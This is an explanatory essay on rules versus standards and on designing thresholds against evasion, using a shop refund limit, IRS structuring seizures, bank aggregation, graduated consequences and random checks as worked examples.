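Legal scholars call a provision such as "no refund above 100 without a receipt" a rule, and one such as "no unreasonable refunds" a standard. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, argued in 1992 that the main difference is timing. Lawmakers work out the details of a rule in advance, while courts and officials work out the details of a standard after people have acted, so everyone else has to predict the result.

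A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard and less to apply. Suppose the shop's owner spends 500 to write a precise refund rule and 1 per refund to apply it. A standard costs 50 to write and 10 per refund to apply, because a manager has to think about each case. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 50 refunds. By Kaplow's argument, rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

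Evasion complicates this calculation because a rule can turn a rare case into a common one, as David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, pointed out in 1999. Hardly any honest customer exchanges a phone for a coat and then returns the coat, but if the shop owner leaves that case out of the refund rule, people have a reason to do it. If the owner adds another precise rule each time, the rules keep getting longer. With a standard behind them, they can stay short, because people gain nothing by arranging an artificial transaction that falls outside their wording. Weisbach concluded that a standard can therefore make tax law as a whole simpler.

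On this reasoning, combining a precise rule with a standard is better than using either alone. Ordinary customers can read the rule, clerks can apply it easily, and the manager needs the standard only for unusual cases. The objection is that officials decide which cases are unusual, so people close to the rule's limit can't tell whether the standard will be applied to them and may give up lawful conduct to be safe. Officials may also use the standard against people it wasn't meant for. There is some evidence on how often these problems occur with structuring.

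### Structuring cases against people with lawful money

TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, examined cases from 2012 to 2014 in which IRS investigators seized money through a civil process, mainly because they suspected structuring. In a random sample of these cases, the auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 investigations.

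| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share of 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful source, but a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful source and no tax violation established | 231 | 83% |

In the 231 cases, the government kept 17.1 million dollars. Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

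Structuring is an offence even with honestly earned money, and some of the 83% of owners probably did split deposits to avoid a report. The sample also left out seizures made mainly for another crime, such as drug dealing, so lawful money may be less common among structuring cases in general. The audit does show that the seizures fitted poorly with the programme's purpose of disrupting criminal enterprises, which means, in this report's terms, that the purpose clause had its own false alarms.

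The law required proof of purpose, but in practice a pattern of deposits just under the limit was enough for a seizure. Investigators relied mainly on that pattern and usually interviewed the owner about intent only afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered it. Few owners contested a seizure in court, and only one in the 252 lawful-source cases got a judge's decision. She won because the government had filed too late.

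In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop such seizures of lawful money except in special circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later wrote to owners about how to ask for their money back, and in 2019 Congress put a similar limit on IRS seizures into law.

A higher threshold would also spare some small businesses. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that the limit has not been adjusted for inflation since the 1970s. The number of reports has grown by about 62% since 2002, and law enforcement used only a small portion of them. A January amendment, the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the limit to 30,000 dollars. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of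 both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that Treasury officials may raise it themselves. With a 30,000-dollar limit, a criminal could deposit 28,000 dollars without splitting it to avoid a report, but a restaurant that takes in 9,500 dollars a week would no longer look suspicious.

### Totals over time

A purpose clause would let the shop's owner refuse a split refund, but only after somebody noticed it. If the till adds up refunds, it can catch the simplest kind of splitting without anyone having to judge the customer's purpose. US banks do this with cash. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank treats deposits at all its branches on one business day as a single transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person. It totals withdrawals separately.

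A limit takes longer to evade when it covers a longer period. Somebody who wants 950 can get it in ten visits on consecutive days if the limit is 100 per customer per day, but if the limit is 100 in any 30 days, the tenth visit can't come until 270 days after the first. If the till resets at midnight, a customer can take 100 just before and another 100 just after. A limit on the total over the last 30 days is therefore better than one for each calendar month. The bank rule partly prevents this kind of evasion by counting weekend deposits as received on the next business day.

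An evader can still send friends, so the property used to link cases matters as much as the period. Two part-refunds on one phone share a serial number, no matter who asks for them or how far apart they are. Adding up refunds by serial number therefore closes the last of the shop's four gaps. It also causes fewer false alarms than adding them up by customer, which would flag an honest person who returns two cheap phones in the same month. Cash has no equally convenient property. Notes have serial numbers, but these don't connect one deposit to another, so banks have to link deposits through people.

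### Graduated consequences

Replacing the single threshold at 100, where meeting the manager feels as bad as losing 15, with several smaller steps would only partly stop customers from shrinking their claims. Suppose the till required identification at 50, a signature at 100 and the manager at 150, and these steps felt as bad as losing 3, 5 and 7. Customers would still shrink claims that were less than 3 above the first threshold, 5 above the second or 7 above the third. The notification zone for AI chips was an intermediate step of this kind.

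If the chance of a check rises gradually with the size of a claim, customers have no incentive to shrink it. Suppose the till calls the manager at random, with a chance that rises from 0% for a claim of 50 to 100% for a claim of 150, or one percentage point for each unit of money. Claiming 1 less then saves an honest customer an average of 1% of 15, or 0.15, but costs 1, so it is never worthwhile.

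The slope adds little to the manager's work. Based on the expected counts from the earlier year of refunds, the manager would get 160 refunds between 100 and 150 under the cliff, and about 177 between 50 and 150 under the slope. But some honest customers with small claims would now have to wait, while some with larger claims would not.

The slope works less well against a thief. If a thief loses the whole refund when the manager checks, the best single claim is 75, which succeeds 75% of the time and brings in 56 on average, compared with a certain 100 under the cliff. But the thief could still claim four part-refunds of 45 and get 180 without a check. Graduated consequences discourage people from shrinking claims but not from splitting them, so the shop would also need to track totals.

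### Random checks below the threshold

The owner can also keep the limit of 100 and have the till pick some smaller refunds for the manager at random. Let B be the benefit of an evasion, c its cost, p the chance that a check exposes it, and F any further loss to a person who is caught, such as a ban or a fine. The expected gain is

(1 − p) × B − p × F − c.

Without random checks, p is zero and the evader gains B − c. Random checks raise p, and the evader then gains on average only if p is below (B − c) / (B + F).

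For a customer who splits 180 into two refunds of 90, B is 180 and c is 5. Each refund has an independent chance q of being checked, so p = 1 − (1 − q)². The table assumes that the manager always recognizes the problem and the shop then recovers any money already paid out.

| Chance of a check on each refund | Expected gain, F = 0 | F = 200 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 175 | 175 |
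| 5% | 157 | 138 | 60 |
| 10% | 141 | 103 | −49 |
| 20% | 110 | 38 | −250 |

Random checks achieve little if the only consequence is losing the refund. To make this evasion unprofitable, the owner must check about 27% of small refunds if the further loss, F, is 200, and about 8% if it is 1,000. Raising F reduces the checks needed, but an honest customer whom the manager misjudges suffers the same loss, and the structuring seizures show how much harm severe penalties can do when proof is weak. The owner should keep the harsher consequences for cases with good evidence.

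Random checks work particularly well against splitting, because each extra piece is another chance of being checked. If each refund has a 10% chance of a check, someone who makes ten refunds has a 65% chance of at least one. The earlier count had 310 refunds between 50 and 100, so checking 10% of them would add only about 31 calls to the manager a year. Because the till chooses refunds at random, the owner could also use the results to estimate how much target conduct stays below the limit, which isn't possible from flagged cases alone.

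The till has to make the random draw for a check after the customer has committed to the refund. Otherwise a customer can cancel whenever a check comes up and try again later, much as the Ratzlafs cancelled at the banks that mentioned a report.

The US government also requires reports of some cash transactions below its usual threshold, though it doesn't choose them at random. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an order in force from September 2026 to March 2027. Certain money services businesses in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. Splitting a sum to avoid these reports is also structuring. But the order is public, so a launderer can take the cash to a county it doesn't cover. A random draw across all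 counties would leave no safe county and require far fewer reports from the border businesses, but it would miss most of the transactions there.
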